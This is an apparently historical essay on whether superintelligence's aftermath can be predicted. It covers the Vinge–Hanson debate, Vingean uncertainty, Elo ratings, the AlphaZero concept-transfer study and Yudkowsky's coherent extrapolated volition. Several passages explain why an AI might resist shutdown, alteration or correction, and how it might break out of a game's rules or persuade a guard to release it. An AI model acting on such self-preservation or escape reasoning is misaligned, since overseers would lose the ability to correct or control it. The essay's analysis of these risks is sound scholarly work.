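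Vinge partly agreed with Nielsen. He recalled having suggested that any goal a human could state and objectively measure would be attainable after the singularity, but he now accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would be unattainable.

Nielsen's examples are good evidence against the claim that the future is unknowable in principle. They count less against Bostrom's definition of unpredictability, which already exempts what people can deduce from physics. They are also of limited use in deciding how a society should govern itself, which depends more on knowledge of courts and property than of quantum states. Nielsen recognised this limit and was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, since such forecasts are already difficult for existing societies.

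### A surge instead of a singularity

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow almost at once or transform the world within weeks. Human scientists already have human-level intelligence, he wrote, and they have not managed to raise it. An AI that merely thought faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and its imagination would be as limited as a human's.

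Even if a much greater intelligence appeared suddenly, More expected it to change the world gradually. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would often have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise around the new machines. He concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He accepted that change would be faster if there were many superintelligences, or if advanced robotics and nanotechnology already existed.

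Hanson expected something similar for economic reasons. If workers became cleverer once, some kinds of production would become cheaper, and an economy growing by 3 per cent a year might jump by a fifth before returning to 3 per cent growth. For growth itself to speed up, each improvement must make the next one easier, and Hanson thought the opposite often happens because people make the easiest improvements first. Computers had helped engineers design better chips for decades without accelerating Moore's law, since the chips had become harder to design.

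More and Hanson were objecting to Vinge's argument about speed. If they were right, people would have time to watch superintelligence change society and revise their expectations, so it would matter less that they could not imagine the results beforehand. But a slow arrival would not make an incomprehensible mind easier to understand, and the arrival might not be slow if the machines could do without human institutions. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, had argued that anyone who raced ahead would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge replied that superhumans would probably soon have their own infrastructure, which would also remove most of the constraints More expected to slow change.

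### The harm done by a word

Several commentators complained about how the word "unknowable" affected other people. Broderick quoted Sandberg's observation that many discussions ended with someone declaring that nobody could predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as religious believers end theirs with "It is the Will of God". Sandberg thought the attitude also made people feel helpless. Bostrom and Hanson both called it a mental block. Hanson said that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people who tried to analyse the period after the singularity, and asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

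The objectors relied on personal experience, and nobody had counted how many people the word had put off trying to predict the future. Their complaint also assumes that the future is at least partly knowable, since otherwise people would lose nothing by giving up. The arguments about goldfish, values and physics were meant to support that assumption.

Leitl (1998) thought the opposite mistake was dangerous. He wrote that people who believe they can make useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth see "a mirage" of being able to plan sensibly. He said that of course people should try to envision the future, but he objected to their trusting what they came up with. Both dangers are real, but they call for different remedies. Sandberg and Hanson wanted more analysis, while Leitl wanted people to rely less on the analysis they had.

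### The case for a horizon

Leitl also gave two arguments for the horizon itself. The first was that nobody could predict the actions of a superhuman mind, because a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. He thought that if he understood a superintelligence to any meaningful extent, either he would be its equal or it would not be a superintelligence.

Hanson (1998) replied that there was a vast region between a wind-up toy and an incomprehensible god. He added that if Leitl made incomprehensibility part of the definition of a god, Leitl would need a separate reason to believe that any gods would ever exist. The reply is fair, but it does not address the fact that someone who could always name a grandmaster's next move could play chess as well as the grandmaster. Predicting everything a cleverer agent does would require being just as clever, although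 predicting the result it achieves may not. Later writers treated this distinction formally.

Leitl's second argument was that the range of possible developments would suddenly grow so large that people could no longer assign a probability to each branch. If every year brought ten possible turns, there would be ten billion paths after ten years. Hanson answered that prediction always becomes harder as the interval grows, whatever the starting date. To establish a horizon, Leitl had to show that there is a special time, and that predicting across it is harder than the length of the interval would explain. Hanson wrote that he had been trying to get Leitl to argue for this stronger claim, but that Leitl kept returning to the weaker one, that prediction is hard.

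A planner also doesn't have to weigh each of the ten billion paths. If Nielsen was right about physics, none of them includes a machine that copies unknown quantum states. A great many would also lead to the same few outcomes if Bostrom was right about values. Sullivan added that being wrong about the future is different from being unable to imagine it. Nobody in 1798 could have predicted 1898, but Benjamin Franklin had already thought of preserving the dead so that people could revive them later. Sullivan said that science-fiction writers are wrong all the time and are in trouble only when they can no longer come up with anything. He thought that people could imagine a great many possibilities for what follows the singularity and that whatever did happen would probably be explainable to them.

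Among the 13 commentators, Yudkowsky came closest to defending the view that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable. He argued that people who picture life after the singularity take their ordinary assumptions and add one change. But those assumptions ultimately come from evolution, the physics of everyday objects and the game theory of mortal beings, and he expected none of these to survive. This threatens Bostrom's prediction about competing superintelligences, because economic reasoning assumes separate agents with conflicting goals and limited resources, and Yudkowsky asked whether any of those conditions would still hold. Yet he was confident that humanity would change and that the outcome would probably be morally worth it. He continued the argument in *Singularity Analysis*, which he began as a response to the discussion.

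Others thought that a horizon existed but moved with the observer. Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" and thought that most people had already reached theirs, since they had no working model of the civilisation around them. Michael Lorrey argued that nobody would ever arrive at the singularity, because people would become more intelligent as they approached it and would see further ahead. Vinge still preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person will be there throughout. He wrote that it seems odd to describe an embryo becoming a child as the embryo moving past a horizon. Lorrey's answer was of little help to anyone making plans in 1998, because they had to plan with the intelligence they already had.

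### What was left to dispute

After Vinge softened his claim, Hanson accepted that future technology might allow styles of thinking radically different from human thinking. He wrote that Vinge's timing was now the central issue, since most thoughtful people would agree that, given a billion years of technical progress, their descendants might create superhuman minds and a world that is very hard to envision today. Vinge thought this was likely to happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI, which might be only decades away.

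Hanson understood Vinge to be saying that progress speeds up with the processors doing the thinking. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become enormously faster over the past century without speeding up progress very much. Finney suggested that computers might make little difference until they passed some threshold. Hanson replied that even if total computing power did come to drive the economy, the economy would double about every two years at the rate computing power was then growing, which might still be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

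The question of timing was never settled. On 16 September, after Vinge had listed several quite different ways in which a singularity might happen, Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle." He had hoped to examine a specific theory, but now thought Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

The announcement that the discussion had appeared in Extropy Online, the movement's own magazine, described the singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview". Thirteen volunteers cannot show what most transhumanists believed, but transhumanists clearly disagreed by 1997, less than five years after Vinge's essay, about whether the singularity was a limit to prediction. Bostrom, More and Hanson all thought that superhuman minds were possible, and More hoped to become one. In 2013 *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted the comments of Hanson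 and seven others alongside Vinge's essay. By then, the view that nothing after the singularity could be planned for had been disputed in print since 1997.

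## Predicting what a smarter agent will achieve

Leitl argued in 1998 that nobody could predict the actions of a superhuman mind. Ten years later Yudkowsky agreed, but argued that people can often predict where those actions will lead. His usual example was chess. A weak player facing the world champion has little idea what the champion will do next, but can be almost certain that the champion will win.

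### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than another grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess that either man would play the best move he himself could see. But his belief lets him predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on those positions.

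His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict which way the car will go at each junction, yet he is confident that it will reach the airport. For this he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city, but not where the drive begins. By contrast, an astronomer predicting the positions of the planets has to start from where they are now and calculate forward step by step.

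According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, people who consider a sufficiently intelligent program become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov at chess, gave up the ability to guess its moves when they made it play better than they could, but they still knew that it would try to win. Arbital named this uncertainty after Vinge, who had once sent the editor John Campbell a story about a superhuman mind and been told that nobody could write such a story.

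Arbital's contributors use an imaginary machine called RandomBlue to show that beliefs about a game's outcome are more than a sum of beliefs about its moves. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about each machine's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. The observer suspects that a strange move by Deep Blue is a good one, but thinks the same move by RandomBlue is a blunder. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out every consequence of every move, and so would not need separate beliefs about the outcome.

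Readers of Yudkowsky's posts found the idea less remarkable than he did. One pointed out that the same is true of a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but anyone can predict the temperature. Another, commenting on *Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008), noted that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable, yet predictably loses. Both comments are correct, and they show that confidence in the outcome comes from past results rather than from surprising moves. People trust a thermostat because they have seen thermostats work, and they bet on Kasparov because of his record.

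### The arithmetic of a rating gap

Chess players have a number for this kind of confidence. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results, and a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Equal players each expect 0.5. With a lead of 400 points the stronger player expects 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and with a lead of 800 points 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player can expect to collect about nine points in the first case and one in the second.

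The formula uses no information about moves. A beginner who knows only the two ratings can predict the result of a match better than a strong player who has studied the opening position but doesn't know who is playing. As the rating gap widens, the weaker player usually gets worse at guessing the opponent's moves but has more reason to be sure of the result.

### Taking the prediction out of chess

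This works in chess because the players' goal is known, the ratings measure their skill, and the rules limit what they can do. It is much less clear that anyone predicting a superintelligence would have these advantages.

The makers of a superintelligence might not be able to predict what it will achieve, much like a passenger who knows only that the driver is excellent and not where the car is going. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy notes that developers may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better, and two equally capable machines with that goal could build very different worlds. Bostrom's track hypothesis doesn't help forecasters much if the makers' own values are this vague.

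Prediction is harder when a machine has several goals, even if all of them are known. If a machine wants people to be both safe and free, an observer has to know how much freedom it would give up for a little more safety, and small differences in that tradeoff could lead to very different societies. Prediction is also harder when several machines have opposing goals. The Elo formula is most informative when one player is far stronger. For equals it gives an expected score of 0.5, which doesn't help predict the winner. An observer who perfectly understood the aims of two evenly matched superintelligences might still be unable to predict which would get its way, or what bargain they would strike.

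Skill is also hard to measure before it has been used. Kasparov had beaten strong players for years, but the first superintelligence would have no record of, for example, running an economy. Its makers could test it on smaller tasks, but they would have to extrapolate from the results. Some tasks are also impossible at any level of skill. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, confidently predicts that the chess program AlphaZero would beat all the world's grandmasters working together, but still concludes from chess that superintelligence is not omnipotence. Yudkowsky has pointed out that in noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy.

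Yudkowsky made the point about noughts and crosses while discussing what happens when the rules are open. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), he calls an agent uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program's play is uncontainable for a novice, but the novice knows that the program won't reach out and upset the board. A machine that could do anything might not keep to the game's rules. Yudkowsky imagines one that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face.

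Open rules do not make a capable agent less likely to get what it wants, since they give it more ways to do so. But observers no longer know which ways to watch, and they cannot be sure that nothing else will change. A chess game does not change the room around it, but a friend who is determined to reach the airport on time might drive through a flower bed. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. A confident forecast that a superintelligence will cure some disease therefore leaves out much of what a government would want to know, such as who will be able to afford the treatment and what the machine will do to hospitals in the process.

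### Aims that serve almost any goal

Some predictions may not require knowing an agent's final goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of many designs would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He thought almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would reveal little about which goal a machine had. But a machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips both need energy and computers, and neither will achieve much if somebody switches it off. Writers on AI call such shared aims convergent instrumental goals.

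Arbital also applies this reasoning in reverse. Explorers who found a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables could recognise that it was well engineered for some goal. They could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a toy case, an agent has to choose between two doors, one leading to a single room and the other to a hall with three rooms, and it will stay forever in whichever room it likes best. If each room is equally likely to be its favourite, it will choose the hall with probability 3/4. With 99 rooms off the hall, the probability rises to 0.99. Being switched off is rather like the single room, because it leaves the agent with no further choices. Turner and colleagues proved more general results for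 a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They found that in environments with suitable symmetries, the best policy keeps more options open for most ways of assigning rewards.

The theorems assume an agent that finds the best policy, but trained systems generally do not find it. A more serious objection is that "most" refers to a count of possible reward functions, and engineers do not choose goals at random. If they have trained a machine to prefer the single room whenever someone asks it to go there, the number of rooms behind the other door does not matter. The theorems are a good reason to expect trouble from a machine whose goals nobody has chosen carefully. Estimating how likely a particular machine is to cause trouble also requires knowing how training shapes its goals.

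Yampolskiy goes much further and claims that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, which he thinks reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible. That seems too strong, because an agent with a small task due this afternoon would have little use for years of self-improvement.

Even the weaker version is useful for planning. Without knowing what a superintelligence will want, people can still see that it may resist being switched off or altered, and that who can switch it off should be settled before it exists. The prediction is much less useful for picturing the world afterwards, just as a town council may know that every bidder for a site wants land without knowing whether the winner will build a school or a casino.

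### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

This rules out predicting all of a superintelligence's decisions, but some may be easy to predict. When a chess program has only one legal move, a beginner can name it. An engineer with a second copy of the program, running identically, could read off every move in advance and still be a poor chess player. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that people may do better than chance.

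Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about what people can know than about how useful that knowledge is. Yampolskiy cares about safety guarantees, which a single unforeseen action may be enough to break, and he concludes that AI can be made safer but never completely safe. Planners often don't need to foresee every action. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes are predictable at a coarser scale even when there is no shortcut for calculating their detailed course. Their result does not settle whether human society after superintelligence would be predictable in this way.

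### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can correctly predict what an agent will achieve without understanding any of its reasoning. Vinge and Hanson had disagreed about whether people could understand superhuman reasoning even in general terms, and chess offers a small test. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero's play that humans lacked, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

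The researchers began with AlphaZero's search, which explores many possible continuations before each move. They compared the line it rated best with lines it rated worse, and looked for a simple pattern in the network's internal activity that consistently distinguished them. Each such pattern was a candidate concept. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the moves a concept called for, and checked whether it could learn them from examples. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Finally, they tested for novelty by checking whether AlphaZero's games could account for a concept better than human games could. This eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than one in fifty of the original candidates.

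Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for these puzzles, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
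| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

One of the ideas the players were learning comes from a position where a grandmaster had simply developed a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance meant that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better game, although the extra bishop move looks wasted. Without the advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called the move clever after seeing the continuation. The player who studied this concept had solved none of its four puzzles beforehand, and afterward solved two of four new ones.

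The training failed to teach other concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the training but not in a related puzzle afterwards. The idea was to give up material for space. The earlier version also reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because old habits were stronger than what they had just learned.

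The evidence is encouraging but thin. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with that pattern and average must have a standard error of at least 0.3 when calculated across concepts in the usual way. The gain would probably still be more than chance, but it might not come from the concepts, since the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they used random positions from its games as a control, but the human study had no such control.

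If the players did learn the concepts, the result is evidence against the view that a superior mind's ideas must be incomprehensible. It also suggests that people can understand such ideas partially. The researchers admit that their descriptions may not capture the concepts fully, so the grandmasters may have learned to use ideas that nobody could yet put into words.

Explaining a superintelligence's plans for the economy would be much harder than teaching chess concepts to grandmasters. The grandmasters already shared AlphaZero's goal, knew all the rules and had spent most of their lives on the game. They also shared some of its concepts, since *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) had found many human chess concepts in its network. The researchers in the grandmaster study had chosen concepts that another learner could pick up, so the study cannot show what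 share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed more than half of the moves. The lesson also came after AlphaZero had found the ideas, so it is evidence that people could understand some of a superintelligence's discoveries afterward, but not that they could predict them.

### What remains unforeseeable

How much people can foresee depends partly on how well they understand the field in which the superintelligence acts. Arbital's contributors, whom Yampolskiy quotes, contrast chemistry with human psychology. Chemists know the rules of their subject in great detail and can explain where they come from, so they can be confident that even a superintelligence would not turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and people have often been surprised by how others manipulated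 them. Someone guarding a superintelligence therefore has more reason to worry about being persuaded to release it than about it turning lead into gold.

The greatest surprises would come from facts that people do not yet know. Yudkowsky imagines showing the plans for an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but would not recognise the air conditioner as a solution, because understanding why it works requires physics that nobody had yet discovered. Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can win using options like this, which people did not imagine, could not have invented and would not understand even if they saw them beforehand.

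An eleventh-century householder could still have predicted that people would keep wanting cool houses in summer and would get better at cooling them. This would have been a good forecast of what later engineers achieved, but the householder could not have inferred from it that air conditioners would need a network of power stations, or that some refrigerants would damage the ozone layer.

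## Shaping how superintelligence begins

If a capable agent's aims are the best guide to what it will achieve, people who cannot picture the world after superintelligence may still be able to influence it by choosing the first superintelligence's aims. Vinge hinted at this in 1993 with his remark about initial conditions, and by 2004 Yudkowsky had a plan for acting on it. But when Yudkowsky believed most firmly in the prediction horizon, he thought that building rules into a superintelligence was dangerous, so his plan was not a straightforward consequence of the horizon.

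### From reaching the singularity to choosing its goals

In *Sites*, a mailing-list announcement, Yudkowsky (1996) described his new essay "Staring into the Singularity" as an attempt to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". In it he also explained why discussing life after the singularity was futile and offered an interim meaning of life: to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

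Two weeks later Yudkowsky told the list why the arrival did not worry him. In his model of a mind, most goals serve some further goal, as when people cross a room to fetch a tissue and want the tissue to stop an itch. He expected a superhuman mind to question each of its goals and eventually look for one that justified itself, and he thought such a goal might override whatever the makers had built in. He concluded that superhuman minds would be ethical, and that programming them with something like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics could backfire badly. If he was right, choosing a superintelligence's goals was pointless as well as risky, because they would not last.

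He gave up this view in stages. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, recalled telling people to worry about reaching the singularity "instead of detailing the Utopia that would come afterwards", and admitted that large parts of "Staring" were wrong. As in his comment on Vinge, he still expected superhuman minds to be ethical, but he was no longer sure that their ethics would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He was prepared to accept that, because he thought humanity would die out eventually anyway. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, then set out the technologies, resources and actions needed to reach the singularity.

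By 2001 Yudkowsky was asking whether a superhuman mind would be good for anyone, and his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features that would make an AI benevolent, or "Friendly". According to the Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Creating Friendly AI*, the book covers the architecture of a Friendly goal system but not the content of the goals. Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote up to 2002 obsolete, and he described his teenage theory of morality as a huge philosophical blunder. The philosopher Armstrong later defended a version of Bostrom's thesis that goals and intelligence are independent, in *General Purpose Intelligence*. If they are, a machine's makers cannot rely on its intelligence to make it kind.

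### How coherent extrapolated volition was meant to work

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, and act only where those wishes agreed. He called these shared wishes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so in Yudkowsky's sense Fred's volition is box B even though his decision is box A.

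The AI would start with a model of each living person's mind, perhaps taken from a complete readout of the brain. It would then estimate how that person's wishes would change under four conditions:

1. The person knows more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
2. The person thinks faster or better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
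3. The person is more like the person he or she wishes to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. His volition does not include the murder.
4. People have "grown up farther together", so the model includes their influence on one another.

Next the AI would measure how far to trust each answer. Yudkowsky named three ways an answer could be unreliable. Spread means the person might end up wanting any of several things. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone will complain whether or not he gets a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At the greatest distance, he would not understand the wish at all.

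The AI would then look for wishes that many people share, weighting them by strength and clarity. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose people's distant future selves had an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could grasp. The AI should not press cheesecake on anyone, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

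Yudkowsky thought people's wishes would agree more than their quarrels suggest, because many disputes rest on errors of fact. He also thought hatreds would tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone would add up. He had no data for this and conceded that 80 per cent of humanity might be selfish even after extrapolation and might vote to exclude everybody else.

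Once the AI could answer hard questions about what humanity wants, it would work out what code humanity would want it to run and replace itself with the result. That might be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. Before the process became irrevocable, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the AI off but not steer it. Yudkowsky would allow them perhaps three attempts with different starting rules, which he equated to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future. He would have considered a team incompetent if it tried sixteen versions until it liked the answer, which would have given it four bits.

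### Leaving the society out of the design

In his first draft, Yudkowsky did not separate the question of which process should run first from the question of what would make "a Nice Place to Live". Two days later he separated them and assigned even his rules for weighing agreement mainly to the second question, because requiring compromise might make it too hard for people to replace the original process with a better one.

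He kept the design of a society out of the starting process for practical reasons. Rules for a society are complicated, they are guesses, and they matter only if people choose to live under the AI's management. A process good enough to run first should also be able to work them out. Above all, such rules are easier to add later than to remove. If the programmers gave each person control over their own share of the future but made a mistake about how people should interact, no collective process would be left to correct it. A collective process that ran first could still hand control to individuals later.

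The extrapolation might go wrong with infants, for example. If the AI extrapolated a six-month-old's wishes without considering anyone else's, it might find no desire in the child's mind to become an ordinary adult. Yudkowsky thought that this would prevent infants from becoming human, though he allowed that a later civilisation might see nothing wrong with it.

Yudkowsky still had to make some choices himself. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), starts from the humans alive when the AI is switched on and lets them decide whether chimpanzees should count too, which favors humans. He accepted that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision, and that someone has to make it for everyone.

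### Bostrom's indirect normativity

Ten years later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated CEV as one example of a broader approach, which he called indirect normativity. The makers of a superintelligence specify a process by which it will find out what is valuable, instead of writing down the answer themselves. Past societies held moral beliefs that now seem badly wrong, and Bostrom saw little reason to think the present generation had got everything right. He thought people should defer to a superintelligence where they could, because its beliefs would probably be more accurate than human ones on most subjects.

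Bostrom compared CEV with alternatives. The makers might instruct the AI to do what is morally right, which would spare them from deciding whose wishes count. But if pleasure turned out to be the only thing of value, the AI might create the pleasure-filled universe of his 1998 comment, using human bodies as raw material. He therefore also considered instructing the AI to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes within the limits of what is morally permissible.

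To compare the instructions in this way, Bostrom needed some idea of where each would lead. Designers who use indirect normativity do not have to describe the future society, but they still have to forecast where each version of the method would lead in order to choose one.

### Four reasons for not planning the aftermath

Writers of this period gave four main reasons for planning how superintelligence begins but not what follows. All four appear in Yudkowsky's writing, though not all at the same time.

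One reason was that nobody can foresee the aftermath. The clearest support for this is Yudkowsky's 1996 announcement, which called discussion of life after the singularity futile. He soon took up the subject himself. *Singularity Analysis*, from 1998, is a series of what he called educated guesses about that life, and *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002) asks whether people who lived forever would run out of fun. By 2004 he objected to rules for a future society only because they were guesses. He was even willing to guarantee that something about the future would horrify people today, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. So the reason that depends most directly on Vinge's horizon had little influence by the time the plan existed.

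Another reason was that a good superintelligence would plan better than people can. *Creating Friendly AI*, Alex_Altair's summary of the 2001 book, lists help with any future problem among the benefits of success. In 2004 Yudkowsky advised programmers never to act without giving some humane higher intelligence a veto. Bostrom's case for deferring to a superintelligence is the fullest statement of this reason. But Yudkowsky did not want the AI to run society. He guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" from it and would then prefer to do humanity's work themselves. The argument also covers only decisions that can wait until a trustworthy superintelligence exists, as later critics of deferral have stressed.

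Yudkowsky insisted most strongly that a bad superintelligence would leave nobody to carry out a plan. An AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, whatever its makers had intended. He wrote that arguing about the good society before solving that problem was like planning the victory party before winning the battle. He enjoyed such arguments but thought them a dangerous distraction, so he announced a charge for speculating about CEV's results on his mailing list, SL4. A $10 donation to the Singularity Institute, where he worked, bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought the right to continue until the singularity.

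This was reasonable advice for a handful of researchers in 2004, but it is weaker as a rule for everyone, because most economists and lawyers who think about the aftermath would not otherwise be designing goal systems. It also treats the outcome as either good or fatal. Many people would survive under an AI that faithfully obeyed a dictator, and planning for that outcome could help them. Yudkowsky did discuss survivable failures, such as robots that protect people from every harm and take away their liberty, but he thought that careless design would usually kill everyone.

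The remaining reason was that it would be presumptuous to fix the values of the future. Yudkowsky thought that the programmers deserved no more say than anyone else. If he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he expected to get at least three wrong. To test whether a plan was fair, he asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would tell them not to write in their own beliefs, so he had to follow the same rule. He also hoped that a process that favoured no particular society would give people less reason to fight over who controlled it. This is a strong argument against making today's values permanent, but people can discuss a forecast or a proposal without making it permanent.

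### Whether the starting goals would last

The strategy depends on a prediction about what happens after the singularity, namely that a superintelligence's first goals, or something that grows out of them in an orderly way, will still guide it after it has rewritten itself many times. Yudkowsky denied this in 1996 but later defended it with an example. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that made him want to, because he knows he would then kill people. On his website, Yudkowsky infers that a mind advanced enough to modify itself precisely will tend to keep its original motives, and that the first such mind's goals may determine the future of all intelligence that originates on Earth.

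The argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a machine ranks futures by a measure U and is considering whether to adopt another measure, V. For now it can judge the change only by U. If π_U is the plan that does best by U and π_V is the plan that does best by V, then

E[U | π_U] ≥ E[U | π_V]

where E is the expected value. By its present standard the machine gains nothing from pursuing V and will usually lose. A machine that wants paperclips and expects to make a million of them will not turn itself into a stamp collector that makes none.

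There are exceptions, some of which Bostrom pointed out in 2012. For example, an agent might change its goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. A larger difficulty is that the inequality assumes a machine with a single consistent measure and enough skill to predict what a modification will do. Early systems may have neither, and their developers can retrain them whether or not the systems would choose it.

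People do not fit the assumption either. Yudkowsky points out that everyone has parts of themselves they would change if they could, and Fred would gladly take a pill that removed his hatred of Steve. CEV needs humans to be like Fred, so their values can improve, and the AI to be like Gandhi, so it keeps trying to find out what they want. An AI with conflicting goals like people's might also revise some of them.

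A machine that preserved its goals would also preserve any mistakes in them. Yudkowsky noted that a machine with a fixed utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes, like U above) will not let anyone tamper with that function. He wanted a goal system that people could still correct after it had rewritten itself. In 2004 he thought it relatively straightforward in theory to keep a well-specified goal stable under self-modification. Later, on his website, he described a formal theory of such self-modification as a research programme he still had to carry out.

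### Small errors at the start

An AI that keeps its original goals can still produce results its makers did not intend. Yudkowsky imagined human values as a sum of 245 components, U₁ to U₂₄₅, one for each psychological drive. A programmer who gave an AI ten commandments would at best transfer rough versions of ten components. The AI would then ignore the other 235, which might include liberty.

CEV avoids the short list but still needs a starting definition of what it means to want something. Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers' choice of definition might have a huge effect on humanity's destiny. He added that a bird singing outside their window might too, because life is chaotic and small things have large effects. If he is right, the programmers may greatly affect the future but have very little control over how it turns out.

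Whether the influence is usable depends on how errors change as the AI rewrites itself. If each rewrite multiplies an error ε by a factor r, the error after n rewrites is ε·rⁿ. If ε is one part in a thousand, ten rewrites make the error slightly larger than the original quantity when r is 2, but reduce it to about one part in a million when r is ½.

Yudkowsky designed CEV to be the second kind of process. Each version of the AI would work out what humanity wanted the next version to be, and better versions would catch the mistakes of worse ones. The programmers therefore had to aim for perfection but did not need to achieve it. Bostrom likewise argued that a superintelligence need not start with an ideal design if its basic design is sound enough for it to recognise and repair its failings.

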